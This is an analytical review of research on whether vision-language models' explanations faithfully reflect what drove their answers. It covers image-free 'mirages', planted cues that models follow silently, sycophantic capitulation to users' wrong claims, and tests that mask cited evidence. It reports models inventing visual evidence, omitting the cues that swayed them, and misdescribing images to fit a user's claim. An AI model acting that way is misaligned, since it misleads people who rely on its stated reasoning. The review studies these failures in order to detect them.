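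A high score without images means that the benchmark can't show how much a model uses images when it has them. Asadi and colleagues claim only this. The score doesn't mean that the model ignores images when it has them.

In their most striking result, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, although it had never received an image of any kind.

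The comparison was uneven because the model had trained on a huge number of questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not. We can learn more about ReXVQA than about radiology from the model's success. The explanations are more worrying for anyone who judges a model by its written reasoning, because they were plausible and the answers were often right, even though neither could have been based on visual evidence.

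### What leakage explains

Leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, could account for a good part of the high scores on public benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, when given no images, did better if the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had been trained on the questions or similar ones. Another part of the scores may be legitimate, since a detailed case history can point to a diagnosis without any scan.

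Qwen2.5-3B is unlikely to have got its chest X-ray result by memorising the private questions, because it came out about nine months before ReXVQA. It probably learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers wrote their questions and answer options. Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent this if the public training questions follow the same patterns.

Leakage doesn't explain the mirages themselves. A model that has memorized an answer could give it without describing a nonexistent picture. The questions in Phantom-0 were never paired with pictures, so they have no correct answers to memorize, and different models described different pictures.

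Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks where they tried this. In MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 subjects when it wasn't told the image was missing, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that when the model behaves as though an image were present, it works in a different mode and uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but in the same instruction they also asked the model to rely on its knowledge and give a reason, which could have changed its answers too. Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, and whichever explanation is right, this method will miss some of them.

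To fix this, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on one of them, about microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter caused part of this drop, because it removed every question that GPT-5.1 had happened to answer correctly without the image and left those whose text tends to mislead it.

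### Whether a missing medical test would matter

Readers who are told that evidence is missing also need to know whether the gap matters. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested this with 307 people who had mild cognitive impairment, a condition that can precede Alzheimer's disease. A model predicted whether each person would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Its inputs included four costly kinds of data: MRI measurements, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and a genotype. Kamalov hid every possible combination of the four.

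Language models then wrote short reports for doctors, using the prediction and a table of how much each kind of data had contributed to it. The writers were three open-weight Qwen2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They were explaining another model's prediction and never saw an image, so the study does not test whether a model can explain its own reading of a scan. Its strength is that the hidden data existed. When a report stated that a missing test would or wouldn't change the assessment, Kamalov could restore the data and rerun the prediction. A change counted if

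|probability with the test − probability without it| ≥ 0.10

The writers produced 51,200 reports about only 40 people. The table below shows the share of statements about missing tests that were correct under four ways of producing a report. The last row, calculated from Kamalov's overall totals, shows the score a writer would get by always stating that the test would change nothing.

| How the model wrote the report | Open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
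|---|---|---|
| Free prose, without being told what was missing | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Free prose, after being told | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Template with an entry for each missing test | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Template, with statements checked against reruns | 69.4% | 99.9% |
| Always "would change nothing" | about 74% | about 83% |

Each free-prose score is based on only 149 to 334 statements. Kamalov's totals also imply that statements taking neither side counted as wrong, so Claude's 6.3% doesn't mean it was nearly always mistaken about the tests.

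By these totals, both kinds of model overstated how often a missing test would change the assessment, though Claude did so much less. The open-weight models said the test would change it 71% of the time, but it did so in 26% of cases. Claude predicted a change 24% of the time, and one occurred 17% of the time. Kamalov concludes instead that the two kinds of model made opposite errors. Claude did miss more of the changes that occurred, about 11% of them compared with 5% for the open-weight models.

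The template helped the open-weight models very little. Claude did much better with it than with free prose, but still no better than a writer who always gave the same answer. This isn't surprising, because a template can make a model write a statement about each test, but the table of contributions doesn't show how a missing test would change the prediction.

Rerunning the prediction with the missing result restored does show the test's effect. In the last method, software checked each statement against the restored data and returned wrong ones with the reason, up to three times. Claude scored 99.9%, which shows that it can correct a report when told what is wrong, but not that it knew the test's effect. The open-weight models often failed to use the corrections. A clinic would not have the missing result to restore, so Kamalov suggests rerunning the prediction with hypothetical values and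 basing the statement on those reruns.

Naming the missing data in the prompt did help with a simpler task. It raised the share of gaps that the open-weight models acknowledged from 48% to 88%, and they almost stopped citing the missing tests as evidence. But in 3.0% of 2,400 reports on people with complete data, an open-weight model wrongly wrote that some data were unavailable. This happened most with the prompt that told the model to name what was missing, and never with the template, which had an entry that could be filled with "none". A template can therefore prevent false reports of missing evidence if it lets the model answer that nothing is missing.

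Some errors began before any report was written. When a person has no PET scan, the first model has to fill in a value, such as the average, or handle the gap some other way. The table of contributions then assigns credit to a scan the person never had. Across the five methods that Kamalov tried, missing data received 12% to 23% of the total credit. A report that copied the table accurately would pass this error on to the doctor.

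### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that mirages follow from the way vision-language models learn. In standard training, a model receives a question Q and an image V, and the training loss measures how little probability it gives to the correct answer A. For the best possible model that ignores the image, the extra loss compared with the best model that uses it is

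H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the uncertainty about the answer, given what follows the bar. The difference, I, is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the question mentions yellow trams and hills, which makes Lisbon 99% likely and one other city 1% likely, and the image shows for certain which city it is. A model that ignores the image then loses only 0.08 bits of information on average. If the question left the two cities equally likely, it would lose a full bit.

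Their second argument concerns what the training data leave out. Ordinary training sets contain no questions with blank or unrelated images, so the loss never penalises a made-up answer to such a question and never rewards a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

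One hypothesis is that when the image is missing, the model internally sums over possible images. This would explain why the scans it imagines show so much disease, because people tend to collect and ask about scans with visible abnormalities.

The argument about lost information is weaker where images matter a lot. In the ten subject areas the researchers used, images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. The argument about missing training examples applies everywhere, and one of their experiments supports it directly. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, only on questions with correct images, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

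Their own method has two stages. The model first learns to match questions with the right images. It then sees each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same subject area, and a wrong image from another area. It must answer the first and decline the other three. Ahmed and colleagues did 15 training runs on ten open-weight models, repeating some models with different random starts. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the models had mirages 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after.

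Most of the reduction in the mirage rate came from the examples with blank and wrong images. The matching stage alone raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. General practice in refusing unanswerable questions left it at 77.3%, compared with 6.1% for training on all four kinds of example. Training with only right and blank images taught the model to recognise a black rectangle, but not to check whether the image fitted the question. It declined blank images every time but still accepted 91.6% of the wrong ones.

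Mirages were hardest to remove when the model received a wrong image from the right subject area, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method cut mirages from 37.5% to 24.4% on these images, compared with 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images. The true rates are probably lower both before and after training, because people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of the mirages flagged by the automatic judge.

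But the trained models also refused more questions that they could have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, needless refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across training runs that differed only in their random start. In one run of InternVL3-8B, needless refusals reached 44.3% and accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%. After training, the researchers made one model less likely to begin a refusal, which cut its needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% while keeping mirages at 10.3%.

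Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions have a blank or wrong image, with the two types in the same proportions as in the test. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the training would prevent three or four mirages and cause about 120 extra refusals of valid images. A hospital might accept that if each refusal only sends the scan to a radiologist who would have read it anyway, but users of a photo app probably would not.

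## Planting a cue and seeing whether the explanation mentions it

An experimenter can add an irrelevant cue instead of removing evidence. Suppose a model is asked whether a street photo shows Lisbon or Porto, and it correctly answers Lisbon. The experimenter asks again but adds "I think it's Porto" to the question. If the model now answers Porto, the added line probably caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether the explanation mentions that line or only visual details such as trams and tiles.

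Because the experimenter chose the cue, they know which omission to look for. A wrong answer that matches a misleading cue is a targeted error, and it is also a silent failure if the explanation doesn't mention the cue. Turpin and Chen, with their colleagues, used planted cues to test text models before anyone tried them with images.

The drawback is that planted cues are artificial. Few street photos have the answer written on them, so these tests can't show how often ordinary photos mislead a model in ways its explanation doesn't reveal.

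### Matching cues in text and images

In May 2025, Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the design to vision-language models, using 100 questions about depth from a benchmark called CV-Bench. Each question asks which of two objects in a photo is closer to the camera. A red box surrounds one object and a blue box the other. The researchers made three cues in the text and a rough counterpart to each in the image:

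| Text cue | Image cue |
|---|---|
| A hint that gives an answer | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

Every question came in two versions, one where the cue favoured the right answer and one where it favoured the wrong answer. The difference in a model's accuracy between the two is the accuracy gap. To rule out chance, the researchers used McNemar's test:

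χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of questions the model got right only when the cue helped, and b is the number it got right only when the cue misled. Suppose a is 25 and b is 5 over 100 questions. The accuracy gap is then 20 percentage points, and χ² is 13.3, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

GPT-4.1 then read the explanations for the questions counted in a, where the model had switched to the wrong answer along with the cue. It labelled the cue "relied" if the explanation gave it as at least part of the reason, "discarded" if the explanation mentioned it but treated it as irrelevant, and "unmentioned" otherwise. Only "relied" counted as faithful. This is a little harsh, because some of these answers may have changed by chance, and their explanations would be right to leave the cue out. In the example above, five answers changed against the cue, so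 perhaps five of the 25 that changed with it did so by chance too.

The researchers tested 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Four of them (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and QVQ-72B) had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. These four acknowledged the cues far more often than the other eight, which almost never did, however much a cue had affected their answers. The four also had smaller accuracy gaps.

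It's hard to credit reinforcement learning alone, since the four models differ from the rest in many other ways. Size doesn't explain the result, because two of the models that didn't mention the cue had 72 and 78 billion parameters, about as many as QVQ. The grouping is also questionable, because Balasubramanian and colleagues placed VLM-R1 among models that learned from written examples of reasoning, although its makers describe it as "R1-style", after a model trained by reinforcement learning. o4-mini and Gemini may mention the cue more often than measured, because the researchers saw only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and had to ask Gemini to write out its reasoning in the answer.

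Even the four reasoning models acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and markings less often than outright hints. They almost never mentioned box thickness or left-right position. They were more likely to acknowledge a cue when it pointed to the wrong answer.

In some runs, the researchers first showed the models 25 solved examples in which the cue always favoured the right answer. Many accuracy gaps were already large without these examples. Adding them didn't make the reasoning models mention the cues more often. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a visible pattern to be easier to report.

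### Reasoning that reverses at the end

Some explanations supported the right answer but ended with the wrong one. In one, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded from these observations that the refrigerator was closer. The explanation never mentioned the planted cue. In another, a model reasoned that the hinted answer was spatially impossible, then followed the hint anyway, writing that it had been instructed to do so, although no such instruction existed.

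Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning, and they found it more often when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. They suggest using it as a warning sign. This makes sense for a reader who has no other way to know that a cue was present, because the reader can notice that the conclusion doesn't follow without identifying the cue. But models also contradict themselves for other reasons, so a reversal doesn't prove that a hidden cue influenced the answer.

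Unfortunately, reversals were less frequent with image cues, where readers most need this sign because models seldom acknowledged those cues. An explanation swayed by a thick box usually reads like an ordinary description of the scene, such as one saying that the floorboards recede towards the wrong object.

### Cues that seem reasonable to mention

Balasubramanian and colleagues also looked at two cues that nobody had planted for the test. In the Waterbirds dataset, a model has to say whether a pictured bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and some birds appear against the wrong background. In the CelebA dataset of celebrity photos, it has to say whether a person is blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in CelebA, so a model that used gender as a cue would do worse on blond men and on women who are not blond.

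The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points and the share of explanations that acknowledged relying on the cue:

| Model | Background: gap | Background: acknowledged | Gender: gap | Gender: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 70% | 5 | 0% |
| o4-mini | 11 | 87% | 7 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 23 | 88% | 10 | 0% |
| VLM-R1 | 64 | 83% | −4 | 0% |

The 12 models acknowledged the background at rates from 41% to 94%. The rate for gender was 0% in 11 models and 1% in QVQ, although many explanations mentioned the person's gender without giving it as a reason. The models that had almost never acknowledged a planted cue often acknowledged the background. The kind of cue therefore seems to matter at least as much as how the model was trained.

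The researchers guess that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use. A lake is a reasonable clue that a bird is a waterbird, and a hint is a reasonable clue to an answer, but gender is a poor reason to call someone blond, and a line's thickness does not indicate distance.

Gender's smaller effect doesn't fully explain why the models reported it less often than the background. The gaps for gender are small, and VLM-R1's runs the other way, so it had no such effect to report. But Gemini's gap for the background and o4-mini's gap for gender were both 7 points, and Gemini acknowledged the background in 70% of its explanations while o4-mini acknowledged gender in 0%. Gemini may even have overstated its use of the background, since it was nearly as accurate when the background was misleading.

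The gap for gender is also less certain than the gaps for planted cues. The researchers couldn't show the same face with a different gender, so they compared different people. If blond men in the photos tend to have darker hair than blond women, a model could do worse on the men without using gender.

Another rival explanation is that models don't mention subtle cues because those cues are hard to detect. Balasubramanian and colleagues sometimes describe gender as subtle, but the models detected it well enough to mention it. GPT-3.5 didn't mention gender when answering Matton's nursing question, which fits better with models avoiding certain reasons than with models failing to detect them.

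In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models on text-only questions. They suggested a wrong answer by presenting it as a Stanford professor's opinion, including it in metadata, or placing black squares beside the option. In each setting, at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers did not mention the cue. The researchers then generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a batch would mention the cue. With the professor cue, that chance rose to nearly 90% in batches of 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the metadata and black-square cues, it hardly rose.

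The metadata gave the answer outright, so it wasn't subtle, but the models still left it out of their explanations. This favours Zaman and Srivastava's guess about reasonableness, which is that models may consider a person's recommendation worth acknowledging.

They also argue that an explanation which omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful". But the 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

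1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person who reads one explanation would still miss the professor about seven times out of eight.

The guess about reasonableness fits the evidence fairly well, but nobody in these studies measured how reasonable each cue seemed before looking at the results, so it is easy to call a cue reasonable just because models mention it. A stricter test would keep the cue the same and change its meaning. For example, an experimenter could tell the model that an annotator had drawn thicker boxes around nearer objects, then see whether the model started to mention thickness. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they have no theory of why models acknowledge some cues more than others.

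### More acknowledgment and more errors

A model that acknowledges a misleading cue more often is not necessarily harder to mislead. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond What They Say* in November 2026, using four open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, models name the colour of a polygon in a computer-generated scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that one eight-sided shape was purple. When marks on the image indicated the option "red", it reported that the shape was red, as if it had seen the colour, and never mentioned the marks, although the shape was still purple.

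Each response falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model chose the endorsed wrong answer and whether its explanation mentioned a cue. Mentioning a cue to reject it counts as acknowledgment. "Resisted" means only that the model didn't choose the endorsed answer, and it may have chosen a different wrong one.

The main comparison used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without any cue. The model answered once with a misleading mark on the image and once with misleading text added to the mark:

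| | Mark only | Mark and text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, cue acknowledged | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, no cue acknowledged (silent failure) | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, cue acknowledged | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, no cue acknowledged | 3 | 1 |

Targeted errors rose from 44 of 50 (88%) to 49 (98%), while silent failures fell from 40 (80%) to 6 (12%). Someone who tracked only silent failures would conclude that the model had improved greatly, even though it gave more wrong answers.

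The reason is clear from how the rates fit together:

silent failure rate = targeted error rate × share of targeted errors not acknowledged

With the mark alone, the model made targeted errors 88% of the time and failed to acknowledge a cue in 40 of those 44 errors, which gives a silent failure rate of 80%. With the text added, it made targeted errors 98% of the time but failed to acknowledge a cue in only 6 of 49, which gives a rate of 12%. The silent failure rate can fall because a model makes fewer targeted errors or because it acknowledges a cue in more of them. Here the model acknowledged a cue so much more often that the rate fell even though targeted errors increased.

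The rise in errors is somewhat uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but includes zero after correcting for the study's 24 comparisons. But errors plainly didn't fall as silence about the cue became less common, and the argument depends only on that.

The other models gave a mixed picture. The second task in the table uses photos from a collection called COCO with recoloured objects. Each arrow goes from the mark alone to the mark with text:

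| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| COCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| COCO, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| COCO, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
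| COCO, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Errors rose in all eight comparisons, but silent failures fell in only three, all with polygons. The added text made the misleading suggestion stronger and also gave the model something easy to mention, so the experiment can't show whether acknowledging a cue has any effect of its own. In most conditions, the models that acknowledged a cue were more likely to have followed it, but leaving out one model reversed that relationship in half the conditions.

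### Mentioning the text and missing the mark

When both cues were present, explanations that mentioned a cue often mentioned only one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 49 targeted errors in this condition, and its explanations mentioned only the text in 35, only the mark in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. They therefore omitted the mark in 41 of the 49 errors, a slightly lower rate than when the mark was the only cue (40 of 44).

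A reader who saw the text hint mentioned in an explanation might delete the hint, thinking it was the only problem. The mark would remain, and the mark alone had misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not ask the models which marks they could see, so a model that left the mark out of its explanation may never have recognised it as a mark. The mark must have affected the computation, because it changed most of the answers, but it could have done so by making the purple polygon register as red. "The polygon is red" would then be an honest report of a misreading, and the model would have had no endorsement to disclose. Asking the model to list every mark in the image would help separate these cases, though the question might also draw its attention to something it had missed the first time.

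The wording of a suggestion also affects how often a model mentions it. In another condition, the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be incorrect. Targeted errors stayed at 43 of 49 scenes, while silent failures fell from 39 to 5. The model mentioned the suggestion more often even though the warning made it a worse reason for an answer, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the guess about reasonableness. A suggestion with a stated source may just be easier to write about.

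Small commercial models from 2026 also produced silent failures when both cues were present. GPT-6 Luna made targeted errors on 19 of 22 questions about art style or visual similarity and never acknowledged a cue. On the COCO photos, it made no targeted errors in 48 scenes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made 20 targeted errors in 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged a cue every time. The samples are too small and the test procedures too different to rank the models, but they show that the share of errors that are silent can range from 0% to 100% depending on the model and task.

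A language model decided whether each explanation mentioned a cue. This was easier than GPT-4.1's task because the model didn't have to judge whether the explanation presented the cue as a reason. Two people checked a sample of 100 responses, and the model's labels matched the final human labels in 54 of 55 cases for image cues and all 58 for text cues. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, agreement was only 80%. An error rate of that size would matter a lot for a result such as 6 silent failures in 50.

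### Asking for the evidence first

One remedy is to tell the model to disclose what it used. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried a prompt that asked the model to give the visual evidence, acknowledge any cues, explain its reasoning, and answer. The prompt resembles a structured template with an extra entry for outside suggestions.

On 40 polygon scenes with both cues present, the new prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures from 6 to 0. Its explanations mentioned the cues more often, as instructed, but the model still made 39 targeted errors, the same number as with the ordinary prompt.

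The prompt backfired on 65 COCO scenes, raising targeted errors from 83.1% to 95.4% and reducing the number of them that the model acknowledged from 7 or 8 to 2. Across 12 combinations of model and task, targeted errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two. Silent failures increased in five and decreased in four.

An entry for outside suggestions can still be useful, because a reader who learns about a misleading hint can remove it and ask again. But the entry doesn't stop a hint from changing the answer, and an empty entry is only weak evidence that there was no hint.

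### A user's mistaken belief

The most natural cue to plant is a mistaken claim from the user. Models often agree with a user against the evidence, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects visual reasoning as well as answers in Grok 4.2 Reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They asked the models about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photos that invite racial stereotypes.

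The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, then asked again with a wrong answer asserted in one of five ways. They put the assertion either in the same message as the question or in a second message, after the model had answered. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer, averaged over the five models:

| What the user wrote | Same message | Second message |
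|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X." | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| An expert's confirmation | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Agreement among everyone consulted | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| "I believe" | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| "I am absolutely convinced" | 24.0% | 23.8% |

It seems odd that a bare statement was more persuasive than an expert's confirmation. When the statement directly follows the question, a model might treat it as an answer key rather than an opinion, but that doesn't explain why it also ranked first when it appeared in the second message. When the five approaches were reworded, the bare statement still ranked first, but the order of the weakest approaches became less clear.

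The pathology questions had the highest rates. When the user objected in a second message, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning gave way in 95.7% of cases. Giving way is less troubling when the first answer was a guess, and some of these may have been, since the questions were yes-or-no and Claude had answered only 94 of 150 correctly. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have known about 38 and guessed another 56 correctly. Guesses would then make up only about 60% of the correct answers, so guessing can't fully explain the 95.7% rate.

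A panel of language models also judged where each chain of thought began to go wrong. For clocks, the error nearly always began in the description of the image. A model that had read the hands correctly now described them to fit the time the user had given. For the stereotype photos, the change usually began with a mention of the user's belief. A reader could spot the user's influence in the explanations of the photos, but the explanations of the clocks would look like plain readings. The panel and the human annotators agreed closely on whether the reasoning had gone wrong at all. Where it went wrong is the least certain of the study's findings, since even the annotators agreed only moderately about it.

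When a model's answer shifted toward the user's claim, its reasoning nearly always did too. Islam and colleagues call such a model faithful, by which they mean only that its reasoning and answer agree. A model that misdescribes a clock to fit the time the user suggested, and then gives that time, counts as faithful even though its explanation never mentions the suggestion. The agreement may also look stronger than it was, because the panel judged the reasoning and the answer in a single prompt.

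To test whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers, the researchers took questions on which a model had accepted the user's claim under all five wordings. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user intervened, left the claim in place, and had the model produce a new final answer. This restored the right answer in 79.2% of 144 cases on the mathematical questions and 31.4% of 102 cases on the pathology questions. They conclude that the answer depends on the reasoning when a problem takes several steps to work out, and much less when the model can judge the image directly.

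The difference between the two tasks is plausible, but the restored reasoning probably contained the right answer as well as the argument for it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the answer and the argument on 50 COCO scenes with misleading cues. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 30 correctly when given its own reasoning from the version without cues, 38 when given only its earlier answer, and 1 when given the reasoning without the parts that identified the answer. Colour questions need far less working out than mathematical ones, so the same may not hold for Islam and colleagues' mathematical questions. To find out how much of the 79.2% came from the reasoning, they would need to test the answer alone on those questions too.

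## Removing or altering the evidence an explanation cites

Planted cues can reveal what an explanation leaves out. To check for cited evidence that the model didn't use, an experimenter can remove something the explanation names, such as the yellow tram, from the image and ask again.

Any damage to a photo can change a model's answer, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the model used the object it cited. The test needs a matched control, an edit of the same size placed where it should not matter. Suppose a model names the right city for 100 photos and cites one object in each. Covering the cited objects changes 12 answers, and covering equally large patches elsewhere changes 9. Most of the 12 changes would probably have happened wherever the patches went, so the cited objects mattered in only about three cases. If the control had changed just one answer, the same 12 changes would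 be good evidence that the model relied on the objects it cited.

### Blacking out the boxes a model cites

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran this test in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (November 2026) on small models that answer questions about videos. They had trained the models to reason in a fixed format. Each line contains a short question, its answer, a time span and the coordinates of a box in the picture, so a reader can find the exact part of the video cited for each answer.

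Every question takes three runs:

1. The model answers from 16 frames of the video, and software records the boxes it cites.
2. The software blacks out those boxes, and the model answers again from scratch.
3. The software restores the frames and blacks out boxes of the same sizes on the same frames, but at random positions. The model then answers once more.

Only questions that the model answered correctly in the first run count. The flip rate is the share of those answers that become wrong, and the result of the test is the difference between two flip rates:

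cite gap = flip rate with the cited boxes masked − flip rate with the random boxes masked

The researchers used two sets of videos. CLEVRER has computer-generated scenes of simple objects colliding, and a typical question is which event caused a collision. NExT-QA has real videos, with questions such as what a baby does as a dog walks away. Each row of the table pools five models, except the third, which pools two. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

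| What the software blacked out | Flip rate | Flip rate for the control | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| NExT-QA, named objects on every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 |
| CLEVRER, decisive objects on every frame | 56.3% | 6.7% | 49.5 |

On CLEVRER, masking the cited boxes changed about twice as many answers as masking random ones. On NExT-QA, the location of the masks made almost no difference. A difference between models can't explain this, because for one model trained on both datasets, the gap between cited and random masking was 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

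Misplaced boxes don't explain the small gap either. On CLEVRER, four of the five models put 76% to 78% of their boxes on the object they named. On NExT-QA, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy checked the boxes with an object detector, and 60% to 62% matched, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes. This check slightly overstates accuracy because a detector of the same family had produced the training boxes. When one of the researchers checked 301 boxes, only 52% were on the right object. But even for answers where every box matched the detector, the gap stayed between −0.1 and 1.1 points.

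Some models could have answered NExT-QA questions without using the video, in which case masking any part of it would have no effect. Blacking out every frame changed 29% of the correct answers, so many of them did depend on the video. Among those answers, masking the cited boxes changed 4.5%, and masking random boxes changed 3.9%. Someone who checked only whether the boxes were in the right places would have accepted the explanations for both sets of videos.

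A positive gap can also be misleading, because a cited box usually hides an object, while a random box in a CLEVRER scene usually hides only empty floor. When the researchers looked only at cases where the random box covered a different object, the gap remained for four models, at 3.4 to 8.3 points. It disappeared for the fifth, which had trained only on NExT-QA and put just 15% of its CLEVRER boxes on the object it named. That model's overall gap of 3.0 points probably arose only because hiding an object matters more than hiding floor.

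### When the same evidence appears more than once

The objects that the models named in NExT-QA were visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average, but the models cited only two. In one video, a model cited the baby in three frames and located it correctly each time. Masking all three boxes did not change the model's answer, perhaps because the baby was still visible in the rest of the video.

Redundant evidence can make an accurate citation look false. If a street photo has two signs that read "Lisboa", painting out either one leaves the other for the model to read. A test that removes one sign at a time would suggest that neither matters, but the model might be unable to identify the location if both were removed.

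To deal with this, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran the detector on all 16 frames to find every object that a model had named, and blacked out all of them. The control boxes were the same sizes but did not cover the named objects. Blacking out the named objects changed 10.2% of the correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. The models judged each answer option separately with a yes or no, and the effect was largest where the right judgement was yes, at 18.0% against 7.6%. When the control boxes mostly covered other objects, a gap of about four percentage points remained, so the named objects mattered more than others in the same video.

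Testing single boxes can miss a large effect, as the last row of the table shows. Masking the boxes that the models cited, usually on one or two frames, changed fewer than a tenth of the correct answers, but removing the decisive objects from entire CLEVRER videos changed more than half.

Redundancy may not fully explain the NExT-QA results. If it did, the cite gap should grow when the citations cover more of the frames in which an object appears, but this happened for only one of the five models. The training examples may also contribute. A larger model wrote them after seeing the right answer, much as in HoloGeo, and the researchers attached the same steps to both a right and a wrong option. In 92 of 100 examples they checked, the steps only located and described things. A model could learn from such examples to write accurate observations alongside its answer without using them to reach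 it.

The researchers can't tell these explanations apart. When they masked the cited boxes, the models cited the same box again in only 14% to 17% of steps and usually moved to another part of the same frame, which suggests the models were finding the evidence elsewhere. But the citations were unstable even under the random masks, which often left the original evidence visible, with the models citing the same box in only 52% to 55% of steps.

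### Editing the things that an explanation names

Most explanations don't give image coordinates, so an experimenter has to work out from the words what to change. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, October 2025) automates this. The tested model answers a question about a photo and then gives its reasons in five or six sentences. A language model picks out the visual feature that the explanation treats as decisive and writes an instruction to change it. An image editor makes the change, and the tested model answers and explains again.

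A language model then judges the result. It gives 1 or 0 for whether the new answer fits the edit, and 1 or 0 for whether the new explanation reflects it:

consistency score = (new answer fits the edit) × (new explanation reflects the edit)

A model therefore gets a point only if it passes both. On 120 photo-question pairs from OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires general knowledge, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pixtral-12B scored 0.504, InternVL3-14B 0.556 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.559.

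The choice of judge affected the scores about as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the features and judged the answers. When Qwen3-235B did both instead, it scored 0.555, roughly what InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL had scored with the Gemini judge. Ding and colleagues reported this comparison only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is hard to know whether the ranking would hold with another judge.

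The original test also didn't account enough for redundancy. In an example from its prompt, a model identifies a doctor by his white coat and stethoscope, and the editor replaces the stethoscope with red headphones. The coat still makes "doctor" a reasonable answer, but a judge might mark the unchanged answer wrong because the test was based on the assumption that changing a cited feature should change the output in a predictable way.

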